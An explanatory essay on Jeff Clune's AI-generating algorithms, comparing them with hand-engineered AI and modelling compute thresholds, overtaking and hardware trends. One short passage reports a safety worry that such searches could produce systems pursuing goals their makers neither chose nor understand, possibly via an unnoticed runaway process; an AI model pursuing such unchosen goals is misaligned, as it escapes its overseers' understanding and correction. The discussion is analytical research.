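# Could AI-generating algorithms overtake hand-engineered AI as computing grows?

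## The claim and the two paths it compares

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, automatically searches for the architecture, learning algorithm and training environments that together produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. The term comes from computer scientist Jeff Clune's 2019 essay *AI-GAs*, which compares this approach with the usual one, in which people invent the components and fit them together. Clune thought the automatic search was more likely to reach general AI first, largely because it can use as much computing power as it is given, and the supply grows exponentially. The obvious objection is that the search may need so much computing power that human engineers will build general AI before anyone can run it.

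Compute is the amount of calculation a program uses. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The amounts are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In modern AI, most compute goes into neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A network's architecture is the set of units it has and how they connect. Its learning algorithm is the rule that changes the weights in response to experience. The most common rule, gradient descent, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, then changes it slightly in that direction. The training environment is whatever the network learns from, such as a set of labelled images or a simulated world with a score.

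In an ordinary project, a researcher chooses all of these and a computer then trains the network. Training one candidate system is the inner loop. An AI-GA adds an outer loop, a search that proposes candidates, compares their results after training and proposes new ones. The total compute is the compute per candidate multiplied by the number of candidates. As an invented example, if training one candidate takes 10^18 FLOP and the search has to try 10,000 candidates, the total is 10^22 FLOP, which is 10,000 times what a researcher would use if they picked the right design on the first try. This multiplication is the basis for the objection that AI-GAs need too much compute. The search can reduce the total by using less compute per training run or by doing fewer runs.

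### The manual path

Clune calls the prevailing approach the manual path and divides it into two phases. In Phase One, researchers discover the building blocks that intelligence might require. A typical machine-learning paper contributes one of them, such as a new type of layer, a better way to set the initial weights, or a memory the network can write to. He lists nearly sixty, calls the list very partial, and asks how long it will take to find the right variant of each and how many more have yet to be invented.

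Phase Two is combining the blocks into a single thinking machine. People rarely mention this phase, and Clune expects it to be enormously hard. The blocks can be combined in a great many ways, and they interact, so a block that works well with some may fail with others. A machine with dozens or hundreds of parts, many of them black boxes, is also very difficult to debug. The notable attempts Clune could cite in 2019 had combined about six to thirteen blocks. Academic incentives are another obstacle, because they favour small teams that publish a few papers a year, while Phase Two might call for one very large team working for years, something like the Apollo programme.

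Much of this rests on a guess that general AI needs many separate building blocks. Clune concedes that a few might be enough, much as physicists have sometimes replaced many pieces of theory with a simpler framework. But he adds that a system that learns everything from a few basic principles starts to look like an AI-GA, so such a unification would validate his approach. This makes the boundary between the two paths somewhat unclear, and we need one to compare their progress. The clearest way to separate them is by who makes the design choices. If human researchers select the architecture, the learning rule and the training data, the work belongs to the manual path, however much the network then learns by itself.

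### The three pillars of an AI-GA

An AI-GA hands all three choices to a search, and Clune calls the three lines of research that this requires its pillars.

Architecture search was the most developed of them in 2019. An outer loop proposes network layouts, trains them, and uses the scores to propose better ones. Such programs had already found designs that beat the best human ones on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image-classification tests that researchers had worked on for years. Clune granted that architecture search took a lot of computing, but replied that training deep networks did too in 2010.

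The search for learning algorithms, often called meta-learning, aims to produce a system that gets better at learning new tasks. One family of methods keeps gradient descent as the learning rule and uses the outer loop to search for initial weights from which a network can master any task of a certain kind in a few steps. The program calculates how changing the initial weights would alter performance after learning, which requires tracing the effect through the whole training process. Another family trains a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, on a stream of different tasks. In the standard version, the weights change only between rounds of the outer loop, so during a task the network can store what it learns only in its activity. The pattern of that activity becomes, in effect, a learning algorithm that nobody wrote. Both families take a lot of compute and memory,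 which Clune notes limit how hard the tasks can be, how long they can last and how many outer-loop steps a researcher can run.

In meta-learning, a person still decides which tasks the system practises on. The remaining pillar automates this too. A program generates the training environments, the reward that defines success in each, and the order in which the learner meets them. Clune distinguishes two approaches. In the target-task approach, the researcher names a skill and the program generates whatever training improves it. He thinks this could work for modest goals but not for general AI. In an example he borrows from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone who tried to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores would get no signal, because every bacterium scores zero. Worse, a score for a very ambitious goal often rewards steps that lead to a dead end.

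Clune therefore favours open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new problems and solutions without a fixed final goal. It is modelled on life on Earth, where gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microbes that live inside them. He hopes that general intelligence will eventually emerge as the solution to one of the generated problems. He considered this pillar the least studied and probably the hardest, and admitted that he did not know what to reward the environment generator for. Nobody had yet tried to combine the three pillars. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that adopts the same three-part scheme, still describes research on generating environments as very sparse.

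### The argument from compute

The case for AI-GAs arriving first is scattered over several parts of Clune's essay. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. An AI-GA needs far more compute than the manual path does, and more than anyone had in 2019.
2. An AI-GA can readily use additional compute as it becomes available.
3. The compute available to researchers will keep growing exponentially for years or decades.
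4. Historically, methods that take advantage of growing compute have tended to win over methods that depend on human design.
5. AI-GAs may therefore produce general AI before the manual path does.

Clune bases the historical premise on the development of computer vision and on Richard Sutton, who had just made the general case in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". Programmers first tried to write vision systems by hand, with poor results. They then designed detectors for edges and textures by hand (HOG and SIFT were two famous sets) and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From 2012 on, they had enough data and compute to learn the whole system from images, and the learned systems were better and easier to apply to new problems. Clune expects the machinery of machine learning itself to change in the same way.

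The precedent is good evidence that learned features beat hand-made ones, but weaker evidence that AI-generating algorithms could overtake hand-engineered AI. The vision systems that won after 2012 used architectures and learning rules that people had designed, and convolution, their characteristic component, is the first item in Clune's own list of manual building blocks. By his definitions, this success of compute over hand-design happened within the manual path. The architecture-search results on CIFAR and ImageNet bear more directly on his claim, though they cover only one of the three pillars and involve narrow tasks.

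An algorithm can also use more compute without gaining much from it. Clune himself makes this point about self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. He writes that no amount of self-play in Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the environment never changes. An open-ended search is supposed to escape this limit, but an algorithm that can make full use of a large computer doesn't necessarily do so.

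Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on timing. Every method has a compute threshold, the amount of compute below which it cannot produce general AI. Exponential growth in compute will exceed any finite threshold if it lasts long enough, but AI-GAs will produce general AI first only if compute exceeds their threshold before the manual path succeeds.

Clune has other reasons that do not depend on compute. An AI-GA skips Phase Two. He also supposes that it needs fewer building blocks found by hand, though it still needs some, such as the type of artificial neuron. And he calls it the only approach that researchers know can work, because Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced the human mind. That shows such a process is possible, but it does little to show that researchers could have enough compute to run one. Clune himself describes the compute that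 natural evolution required as unfathomable.

### How confident Clune was

Clune thought it "more likely that the AI-GA path will produce general AI first", but he was highly uncertain and thought either path could win. In the near to middle term he expected the manual path to produce better and more useful systems, just as the hand-designed features HOG and SIFT worked better for computer vision before 2012. He granted that the manual path had an advantage because it is more compute-efficient and the compute AI-GAs need was not yet available. He wrote that his confidence in AI-GAs would have greatly increased if vastly more compute had appeared overnight.

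He was even more cautious about generating environments. He thought it might take orders of magnitude more compute than existed, and he called it an open question whether that compute would arrive before the manual path produced general AI. But he predicted that researchers would work out what role environments played in evolution and find a way to imitate it with orders of magnitude less compute. He did not estimate how much compute would be needed or how much could be saved. His recommendation to spend more on AI-GAs did not depend on such estimates, since he thought even a 1 to 5 per cent chance of their coming first would justify it.

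Clune has not always hedged the claim. In the abstract of a talk later in 2019, *How Meta-Learning Could Help Us Accomplish Our Grandest AI Ambitions*, he called creating AI-GAs the fastest path to truly powerful AI and described the approach as "an all-in bet on meta-learning". His *Jeff Clune CV* lists him as a co-founder of Recursive since January 2026. The company launched with a similar claim about self-improving AI, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*.

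Clune has also changed his view of how much computing power an AI-GA would need. In a later set of lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, he says that an AI-GA can be made without a planet-sized computer by building on large datasets that humans have produced. The 2019 essay included an early version of this idea, suggesting that the environment generator be given access to the internet. Human data could greatly reduce the computing power needed, but it is a weaker reason to expect AI-GAs to arrive first, because researchers on the manual path can train on the same data.

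### Why an AI-GA need not imitate evolution

Clune does not classify AI-GAs as evolutionary computing, though readers tend to because evolution is the main precedent. Evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps some for their merit or novelty, is one of several possible outer loops. Gradients can also drive the outer loop, as they do when a program traces the effect of initial weights through training. Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next trial, could in principle do so too, but it would first need to get better at searching over very many variables. Clune's other reason is tactical. Many machine-learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods, and he did not want them to dismiss his idea by association.

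If an AI-GA had to repeat evolution, the compute behind natural evolution would be a fair first estimate of how much it needs. If its outer loop can use better information than survival and random mutation provide, that estimate is closer to an upper bound, and the AI-GA could need far less. How much less depends on algorithms that did not exist in 2019.

### An early response

AI safety researchers discussed the essay soon after it appeared. Much like Clune, they said that AI-generating algorithms could succeed sooner than hand-engineering because they need fewer building blocks, at least if they don't require too much compute. One researcher thought the approach was a natural one to pursue, especially given the growth of compute, but suspected it would be harder than it looks. The search needs so much experience that most of it has to come from simulation. He thought the complexity of the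 real world had been crucial to the evolution of intelligence, and that simulators such as Neural MMO, a game world shared by many artificial agents, came nowhere near it.

This objection is about compute as well as feasibility, because a richer simulated world increases the compute needed for every pass through the inner loop. It contradicts Clune's prediction that researchers can reduce the evolutionary process to a few essentials that take little compute. Neither side had measurements.

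The same reviewer also doubted Clune's picture of success. Clune thought that adding the last missing ingredient could set off a runaway process with an amount of compute that had previously achieved little, though he thought this unlikely to happen soon. The reviewer expected the search to produce gradually better learning algorithms, leaving time to notice and study the faulty ones. If Clune is right, the compute threshold is hard to predict, because failure at a given scale could mean either too little compute or a missing ingredient. Gradual improvement would let researchers extrapolate from smaller runs.

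The safety worry was that an AI-GA is meant to produce the kind of system many in the field hoped to avoid, one that learns to pursue goals its makers neither chose nor understand. That bears more on whether anyone should build AI-GAs than on whether they would overtake hand-engineered AI.

Which path would win depends on three quantities that Clune left open. The first is how fast compute grows, and for how long. The second is how much compute an AI-GA needs to work, which could be anything from the amount natural evolution used down to a small fraction of it. The third is how much each path gains from added compute. If hand-designed systems benefit just as much, the growth that brings AI-GAs within reach also brings the manual path closer to its goal.

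## How falling hardware costs turn a large cost into a shorter delay

An AI-GA might need a million times more compute than anyone can buy today. That shortfall is six orders of magnitude, and it would eventually disappear if the compute people can afford grew by an order of magnitude every few years. The AI-GA could still succeed first if the manual path takes longer than that. Simple formulas can turn a shortfall into a waiting time and show how easily the answer changes. The worked examples illustrate the arithmetic, mostly with invented numbers, and are not forecasts.

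### How long compute takes to reach a threshold

Let K be an AI-GA's compute threshold, C the compute of the largest run anyone can afford today, and g the number of orders of magnitude by which C grows each year. The shortfall is log10(K/C) orders of magnitude, and growth removes g of them a year, so:

wait in years = log10(K/C) / g

The result depends heavily on whether g measures growth in hardware price-performance or in the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the price-performance of AI hardware improves 1.35x a year, which makes g about 0.13. Developers' largest training runs have grown faster because budgets have grown too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* mentions 5x a year as a pace that leading laboratories might still keep up, which makes g about 0.70.

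| Shortfall (K/C) | Wait at 5x a year | Wait at 1.35x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 4.3 years | 23 years |
| Millionfold | 8.6 years | 46 years |
| Billionfold | 12.9 years | 69 years |
| Trillionfold | 17.2 years | 92 years |

Going from a millionfold to a trillionfold shortfall multiplies the cost by a million but only doubles the wait. Clune's optimism rests on this arithmetic. If an estimate of K is ten times too low, the error adds 1.4 years at the fast rate and 7.7 years at the slow one. An error in g matters more because it changes the time needed to close the whole shortfall. Falling hardware prices alone produce the slow rate, while the fast rate also requires spending to keep rising.

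Ajeya Cotra used this kind of model in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains it, she asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when a project could afford that much. Nobody knew K, so she used a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude. Her median date was about 2050.

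That date now looks too late, more because the forecast underestimated growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it) than because of the wide uncertainty about K. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that the forecast assumed growth of 3.6x a year, while later data put the figure at 10.7x. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at the first rate and 11.7 years at the second. Most of the error came from the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had said was the part of the model she had researched least.

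Better algorithms lower *K*. If they lower it by *a* orders of magnitude per year, the shortfall shrinks by *g* + *a* per year instead of *g*. However, the 10.7x figure comes from improvements in training the kinds of models people already build. These improvements help an AI-GA to the extent that they reduce the compute its inner loop needs, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of candidates it has to try.

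The formula also holds only if g stays constant. Suppose compute grows 5x a year for five years and 1.35x a year after that. A thousandfold shortfall still takes 4.3 years to close, but a millionfold one takes 24 years instead of 8.6. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes the same effect in projections of how long a task AI systems can complete. A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones, because developers reach the near ones while growth is still fast. If AI-GAs have a higher threshold than the manual path, a slowdown delays them more. If growth stops, compute never reaches a threshold above its final level. Cotra assumed such limits. She expected hardware prices to stop falling after six orders of magnitude, and capped spending on a training run at 1 per cent of the largest economy's output.

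C must also be the compute that someone will actually give to an AI-GA, which may be much less than the largest run in the world uses. If AI-GA projects get 1 per cent of the compute used in the largest manual-path runs, their shortfall is 100 times greater. That adds 2.9 years at growth of 5x a year, or 15 years at 1.35x.

Finally, some computing has to happen in sequence, however many chips there are. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this among the things that a single figure for effective compute leaves out. It could matter a lot for an AI-GA, because the outer loop uses the results of one round to choose the candidates for the next. If a search needs 10,000 rounds and each takes a day, the search takes about 27 years. More chips would allow more candidates per round, but they would shorten the search only if testing more candidates per round reduces the number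 of rounds needed, or if the chips also speed up the training of each candidate.

### When to start a very long computation

The threshold model treats a run as either affordable or not. But a group could start a search on today's hardware and let it run for decades, so we need to know when starting early makes sense.

In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, answered this for a group that has a fixed budget and buys one computer. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. In general terms, suppose a job would take W years on today's hardware and speed doubles every T years. If the group waits s years before buying, its computer is 2^(s/T) times faster, and it finishes after

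s + W / 2^(s/T) years.

Waiting another year delays the start by a year but also shortens the run. A long run shrinks by more than a year for each year of waiting, so the group should wait until the run would take T/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 times the doubling time T. The best time to start is therefore after T·log2(W·ln 2/T) years, where W is the number of years the run would take if it started now.

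If a job would take 1,000 years on today's hardware and the computing power a group can buy doubles every 2 years, the group should wait 16.9 years and run the job for 2.9, finishing after 19.8. If the job would take a million years, the group should start after 36.8 years and finish after 39.7. Making the job a thousand times bigger adds only about twenty years. With the 18-month doubling that Gottbrath and colleagues used, the best run lasts about 26 months, and they concluded that anyone with a shorter job should start at once. For jobs slightly longer than that, waiting gains little. A job of 41.2 months finishes only 3.25 months sooner if the group waits a year before starting.

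This is the threshold model with the run time added. If C is the compute that today's machine can deliver in T/ln 2 years, both formulas give the same starting date. So on these assumptions, a run becomes worth starting once it would take a few years or less.

Researchers in other fields have rediscovered the result. Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, described a race between a group that starts a simulation now and a competitor that waits for a faster computer, and warned that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied similar reasoning to starships. Later, faster ships may overtake voyagers who leave early, which gives everyone a reason to wait. Kennedy found that there is still a best time to leave.

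Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, adapted the calculation to AI. They asked when a developer with a fixed deadline should start training, and found that the best run lasts 1 divided by the continuous yearly growth rate. If only hardware improves, with price-performance doubling every 2.46 years, that rate is 0.281 and the best run lasts 3.6 years. If algorithms also improve and the developer must commit to one at the start, starting early loses more, so the best run is shorter. Epoch AI puts the limit on a run's length at 8.6 months, using its later estimates of 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x for algorithms.

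These assumptions fit an AI-GA search less well than a single training run, because the search's inner loop consists of many separate runs and a group can move to new hardware between candidates. If the search is the same 1,000-year job, speed doubles every two years, and the group always has the newest machine, the search finishes after 16.9 years, about when the group that waited would be starting. The group that starts early has to keep paying for new machines, though, whereas the group that waits pays once. About half of the computing happens in the last two years, so even here the early years contribute little of the total.

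Early work may still contribute knowledge. Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that the group already knows what program to run and how long it will take, but nobody knows either for an AI-GA. A group that waits seventeen years will have a much faster computer but still won't know what to reward an environment generator for. The calculation gives a reason to delay the full-scale search, but almost no reason to delay the small experiments that would show how to design it.

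### Overtaking a rival that also improves

So far the manual path has appeared only as a deadline. But hand-designed systems also improve with compute, and researchers keep having ideas. To include both, suppose we can measure the capability of the two kinds of system on one scale, and that the manual path is ahead by D. Each order of magnitude of compute adds bA to the AI-GA's capability and bM to the manual path's. Human ideas add a further r a year to the manual path. If both paths' compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then:

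years to overtake = D / ((bA − bM)·g − r)

If r is at least (bA − bM)·g, the AI-GA never catches up.

For example, let D = 6, bA = 1, bM = 0.5, g = 0.6 and r = 0.1. The AI-GA gains one unit per order of magnitude of compute, so with a lead of six units to close, it would need a million times more compute to match today's manual systems. That would take ten years if manual systems didn't improve. Because they do, the lead shrinks by only 0.2 units a year, and overtaking takes 30 years. If r is 0.2, it takes 60 years, and if r is 0.3, the AI-GA never overtakes the manual systems.

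The outcome is so sensitive because it depends on a small difference between larger numbers. If growth in compute halves, from 0.6 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the wait goes from 30 years to 120. In the threshold model, halving g only doubles the wait. The outcome is also sensitive to budgets. If the manual path's compute still grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year but the AI-GA's grows by only 0.4, the lead in this example stops shrinking.

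Even if the AI-GA would eventually overtake the manual path, it may not produce general AI first. In the original example, the manual path gains 0.4 units a year and the AI-GA gains 0.6, but the AI-GA starts six units behind. Suppose general AI is eight units above today's best manual systems. The manual path gets there in 20 years, and the AI-GA, which has to cover fourteen units, gets there in 23.3. The AI-GA would not have overtaken until year 30, ten years after the manual path produced general AI. The AI-GA gets there first only if general AI is more than twelve units above today's best manual systems. In this model, then, Clune's claim holds only if general AI is hard to reach and AI-GAs make better use of compute.

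The model uses straight lines for convenience. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same form for existing systems, treating capability as a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. Its main analysis assumes that better algorithms raise the whole line by the same amount, but the paper also considers the possibility that they make the line steeper, so that an idea helps more when more compute is available. In the overtaking model, such ideas would increase bM as well as r.

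There is evidence that this happens. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers at the frontier of compute gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands from better algorithms, while smaller developers gained far less. If so, r partly depends on g, and the two shouldn't be separate terms. The extreme case is that human ideas help only in proportion to the growth of compute, so that r = c·g for some constant c. The formula then becomes:

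years to overtake = D / ((bA − bM − c)·g)

The growth rate of compute now affects only when the AI-GA overtakes. Whether it overtakes at all depends on which path gains more from each tenfold increase in compute, including the gains from ideas. In the example, halving the growth rate would double the wait to 60 years instead of quadrupling it to 120.

Ideas may not depend on compute this much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they might look for ideas that work at a fixed scale, and the manual path would keep improving while the AI-GA did not. However, the AI-GA would also benefit from human ideas. Clune expects researchers to find ways of imitating evolution that take much less compute, so r should be the manual path's gain from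 ideas minus the AI-GA's.

### Why a threshold could give little warning

In the overtaking model, people can see in advance that the AI-GA is catching up, because its results improve steadily and hand-engineered AI's lead shrinks by a similar amount each year. With a threshold, success could come without such visible progress. If a method achieves nothing of interest below K, and compute grows 5x a year, then the largest affordable run has 0.8 per cent of the compute it needs three years before success, and 20 per cent one year before. All of the runs before success fail, and each failure shows only that K is greater than the compute used. A test with ten times as much compute has to wait another 1.4 years, or 7.7 years if compute grows only as fast as hardware price-performance improves.

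K can also fall suddenly. If a new idea cuts K a thousandfold, the wait shortens by 4.3 years at 5x a year. If K had been less than a thousand times C, the method could work immediately on existing hardware. The runaway process that worried Clune could begin this way, and he added that the first scientist to set one off might not realise it until afterwards. He expected signs of progress well before then, but thought a large jump was possible when nobody believed an AI-GA was in sight.

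Small-scale tests might not reveal such an idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that improvements that depend on scale can look modest in small experiments, which makes the important ones hard to recognise before committing a lot of compute. That result comes from language models, and it is unknown whether AI-GAs behave the same way. A sharp threshold is also an assumption, and the safety reviewer of Clune's essay expected gradual improvement.

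A lack of visible progress would also make the search harder to fund. The manual path produces systems that people can use and pay for along the way, which helps developers fund larger runs. An AI-GA with a sharp threshold would produce nothing comparable before reaching it. Its C might then stop growing even as compute became cheaper, making the wait much longer than a formula based on the industry's growth rate would give.

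## Where the growth in computing comes from and whether it continues

Most of the 5x yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs comes from developers spending more money, and they can't keep raising their spending that fast for decades. If an AI-GA needs a very large amount of compute to work, reaching that amount will depend mainly on falling hardware prices.

### What makes up the growth

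The 5x rate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), is the yearly growth since 2020 in the computing used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In Epoch AI's table of past runs, GPT-3 held the record in May 2020 with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the record grew about 1,600-fold in just over five years, or 4.2x a year. If the largest run had grown 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because data on closed models have been limited since early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

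| Source of growth | Epoch AI's estimate | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49x a year | Chips sold from 2023 to 2025 |
| Spending on a training run | 3.5x a year | November 2026 |
| Length of a training run | 1.4x a year | Since 2020 |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Three to four years for a new number format to spread | May 2025 |

These rows overlap. For example, a longer run costs more because it uses the chips for longer, so spending already reflects run length. The first two rows alone account for the overall rate, since 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2. Measured in orders of magnitude, spending contributes about three-quarters of the growth and price-performance the rest.

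Hardware gets cheaper only when its price-performance improves. The same search then costs less, and a group with a fixed budget can run a bigger one. Growth in computing that comes from developers spending more doesn't make a given search cheaper, so it benefits only groups that can raise their own budgets.

Epoch AI calculated the 1.49x figure by dividing the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The uncertainty range runs from 1.36x to 1.66x, so the older estimate of 1.35x lies just below it. At the newer rate, falling hardware prices alone would close a millionfold shortfall in 35 years instead of 46. However, the data cover only three years. Price-performance rose by 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the faster growth came with a single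 change of chip generation, the figure is a weak basis for projecting several decades ahead.

Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Faster chips can also cost more, so they are not necessarily cheaper per calculation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it is about 200 times as fast, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective.

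The length of training runs may be the first source of compute growth to level off. If runs keep getting longer by 1.4x a year, Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year, unless developers compensated by using more chips. Runs may have stopped getting longer already, since Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months.

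Lower precision is also a limited source of growth. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and AI chips can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits. Most training now uses 16 bits. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projects that 8-bit training could be standard by about 2028, and that 4-bit training may follow if developers can keep it stable. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, going from 16 bits to 4 makes training four times faster. That is 0.6 orders of magnitude, less than a year of growth at the current rate, and developers can't halve the number of bits many more times. The 1.49x figure excludes these gains because it counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one.

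### Money, chips and power in 2025 and 2026

Hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centres, have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and in May 2026 they were planning similar growth for that year. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output.

The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to a June projection in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Past that point they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Their spending can still grow, but that depends more on whether lenders and investors expect AI to pay off. The AI laboratories' own budgets showed no sign of a limit yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists November 2026 estimates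 that spending on compute grows 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the computing used in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. The bottlenecks in production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data, and the advanced packaging that joins the two, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The processors themselves did not limit production. By early 2026, demand had also driven up the prices of ordinary memory and storage chips, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes.

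The price of renting an AI chip rose as well. A one-year contract for an H100, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as its unit of comparison, cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Providers had no chips left to rent without a long contract. The same hardware had become 38 per cent more expensive, which cancels about ten months of improvement at 1.49x a year. Prices were still rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs found that one provider, Runpod, had raised its list price from $3.29 to $3.99 an hour between August and October.

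Epoch's price-performance figure doesn't reflect the rise in rents, because it uses purchase prices and ends in 2025. The rise doesn't show that the long-term trend has reversed, since manufacturers may catch up with demand. But in 2026 a group that rented H100s for a search got less compute for its money than it would have a year earlier. It was also competing with the users of existing AI systems. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated in May 2026 that these users' demand for output was growing much faster than the supply of computing power.

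The outlook for power and construction has improved. When Epoch AI argued that longer lead times would slow scaling, Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, which needs more than 1.5 gigawatts, was due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Even so, the capacity of the largest data centre is growing more slowly than training runs have. Epoch AI reports that this capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year.

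### Projections to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible limits on training runs: power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the unavoidable delays within a training computation). Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported at the time that power and chip production looked like the biggest obstacles.

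In *AI in 2030*, Epoch later projected about 10^29 FLOP, half the earlier figure. The earlier figure is an estimate of what is technically feasible, while the later one extends current trends. The chips and other equipment for a run of that size would cost around $200 billion and draw about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power plants generate. Epoch found no technical obstacle that would clearly prevent such a run and considered investment the greatest uncertainty.

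Both figures imply that growth will slow. If the largest run grew 5x a year from Grok 4 onwards, it would pass the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch considered feasible in spring 2029, and reach eight times that, 1.6 × 10^30, by July 2030. Reaching 10^29 by July 2030 takes only 2.9x a year. So a forecast that scaling will continue to 2030 doesn't imply that it will continue at 5x a year.

The outlook after 2030 is worse. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating about six years of scaling would take another 20 to 25 years. If compute now grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, it would then grow by 0.17 to 0.23, or roughly 1.5x to 1.7x a year. That is close to the growth from improvements in price-performance alone.

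### When spending stops outgrowing the economy

Capital spending on AI is about 1 per cent of world output. If it kept growing by 70 per cent a year while output stayed the same, it would reach a tenth of world output in 4.3 years and all of it in 8.7. Spending growth therefore has to slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while, because the developer can take a larger share. Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run uses about 2.5 per cent of the installed capacity of AI chips, and that this capacity grows 2.3x a year. If the compute used for a frontier run grew 5x a year, it would take up all of that capacity in less than five years.

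The table shows how the growth of the largest run changes as its budget grows more slowly, assuming price-performance keeps improving at 1.49x a year.

| Growth in spending on the largest run | Growth in compute | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x a year, the current estimate | 5.2x a year | 8.4 years |
| 1.7x a year, like hyperscalers' capital spending | 2.5x a year | 15 years |
| 3 per cent a year, like the economy | 1.53x a year | 32 years |
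| None | 1.49x a year | 35 years |

Spending that grows only as fast as the economy adds little to the growth in computing. If the largest run reaches 10^29 FLOP in 2030 and spending then grows by 3 per cent a year, each further tenfold increase takes 5.4 years instead of 1.4. The largest run would then reach 10^30 FLOP in about 2035 and 10^35 in about 2062.

The world's total compute would slow more gradually, because chips keep working after the year companies buy them. If sales had been growing 2.5x a year and spending then stopped growing, the total would still grow about 1.9x in the first year and 1.7x in the second, assuming no chips wear out. After that, its growth rate would approach that of price-performance.

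Price-performance may not keep improving for that long either. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis in which AI hardware can still improve at least 50-fold. At 1.49x a year, a 50-fold improvement takes ten years. For computing to grow a millionfold in 32 years, price-performance would have to improve about 390,000-fold. The 50-fold figure is a minimum, so an improvement that large may be possible, but it would probably take a different kind of hardware. Cotra's forecast was more optimistic and left room for a millionfold improvement.

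Spending could keep growing quickly if AI greatly accelerated the economy. In a simplified economic model described by Epoch AI, a large enough training run can automate all work, and the optimal level of investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output. Such spending would help pay for an AI-GA, but it is a poor reason to expect AI-GAs to produce general AI first. If hand-designed systems can do enough of the world's work to remove the limit on spending, they are probably already close to general AI. Otherwise, spending growth slows, and an AI-GA that needs a lot of computing has to wait much longer.

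### How much compute a search project could get

At the end of 2025, the world's working AI chips had roughly the computing power of 16 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million, and the five best-resourced laboratories together probably had less than half the total. The rest served other AI developers and tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

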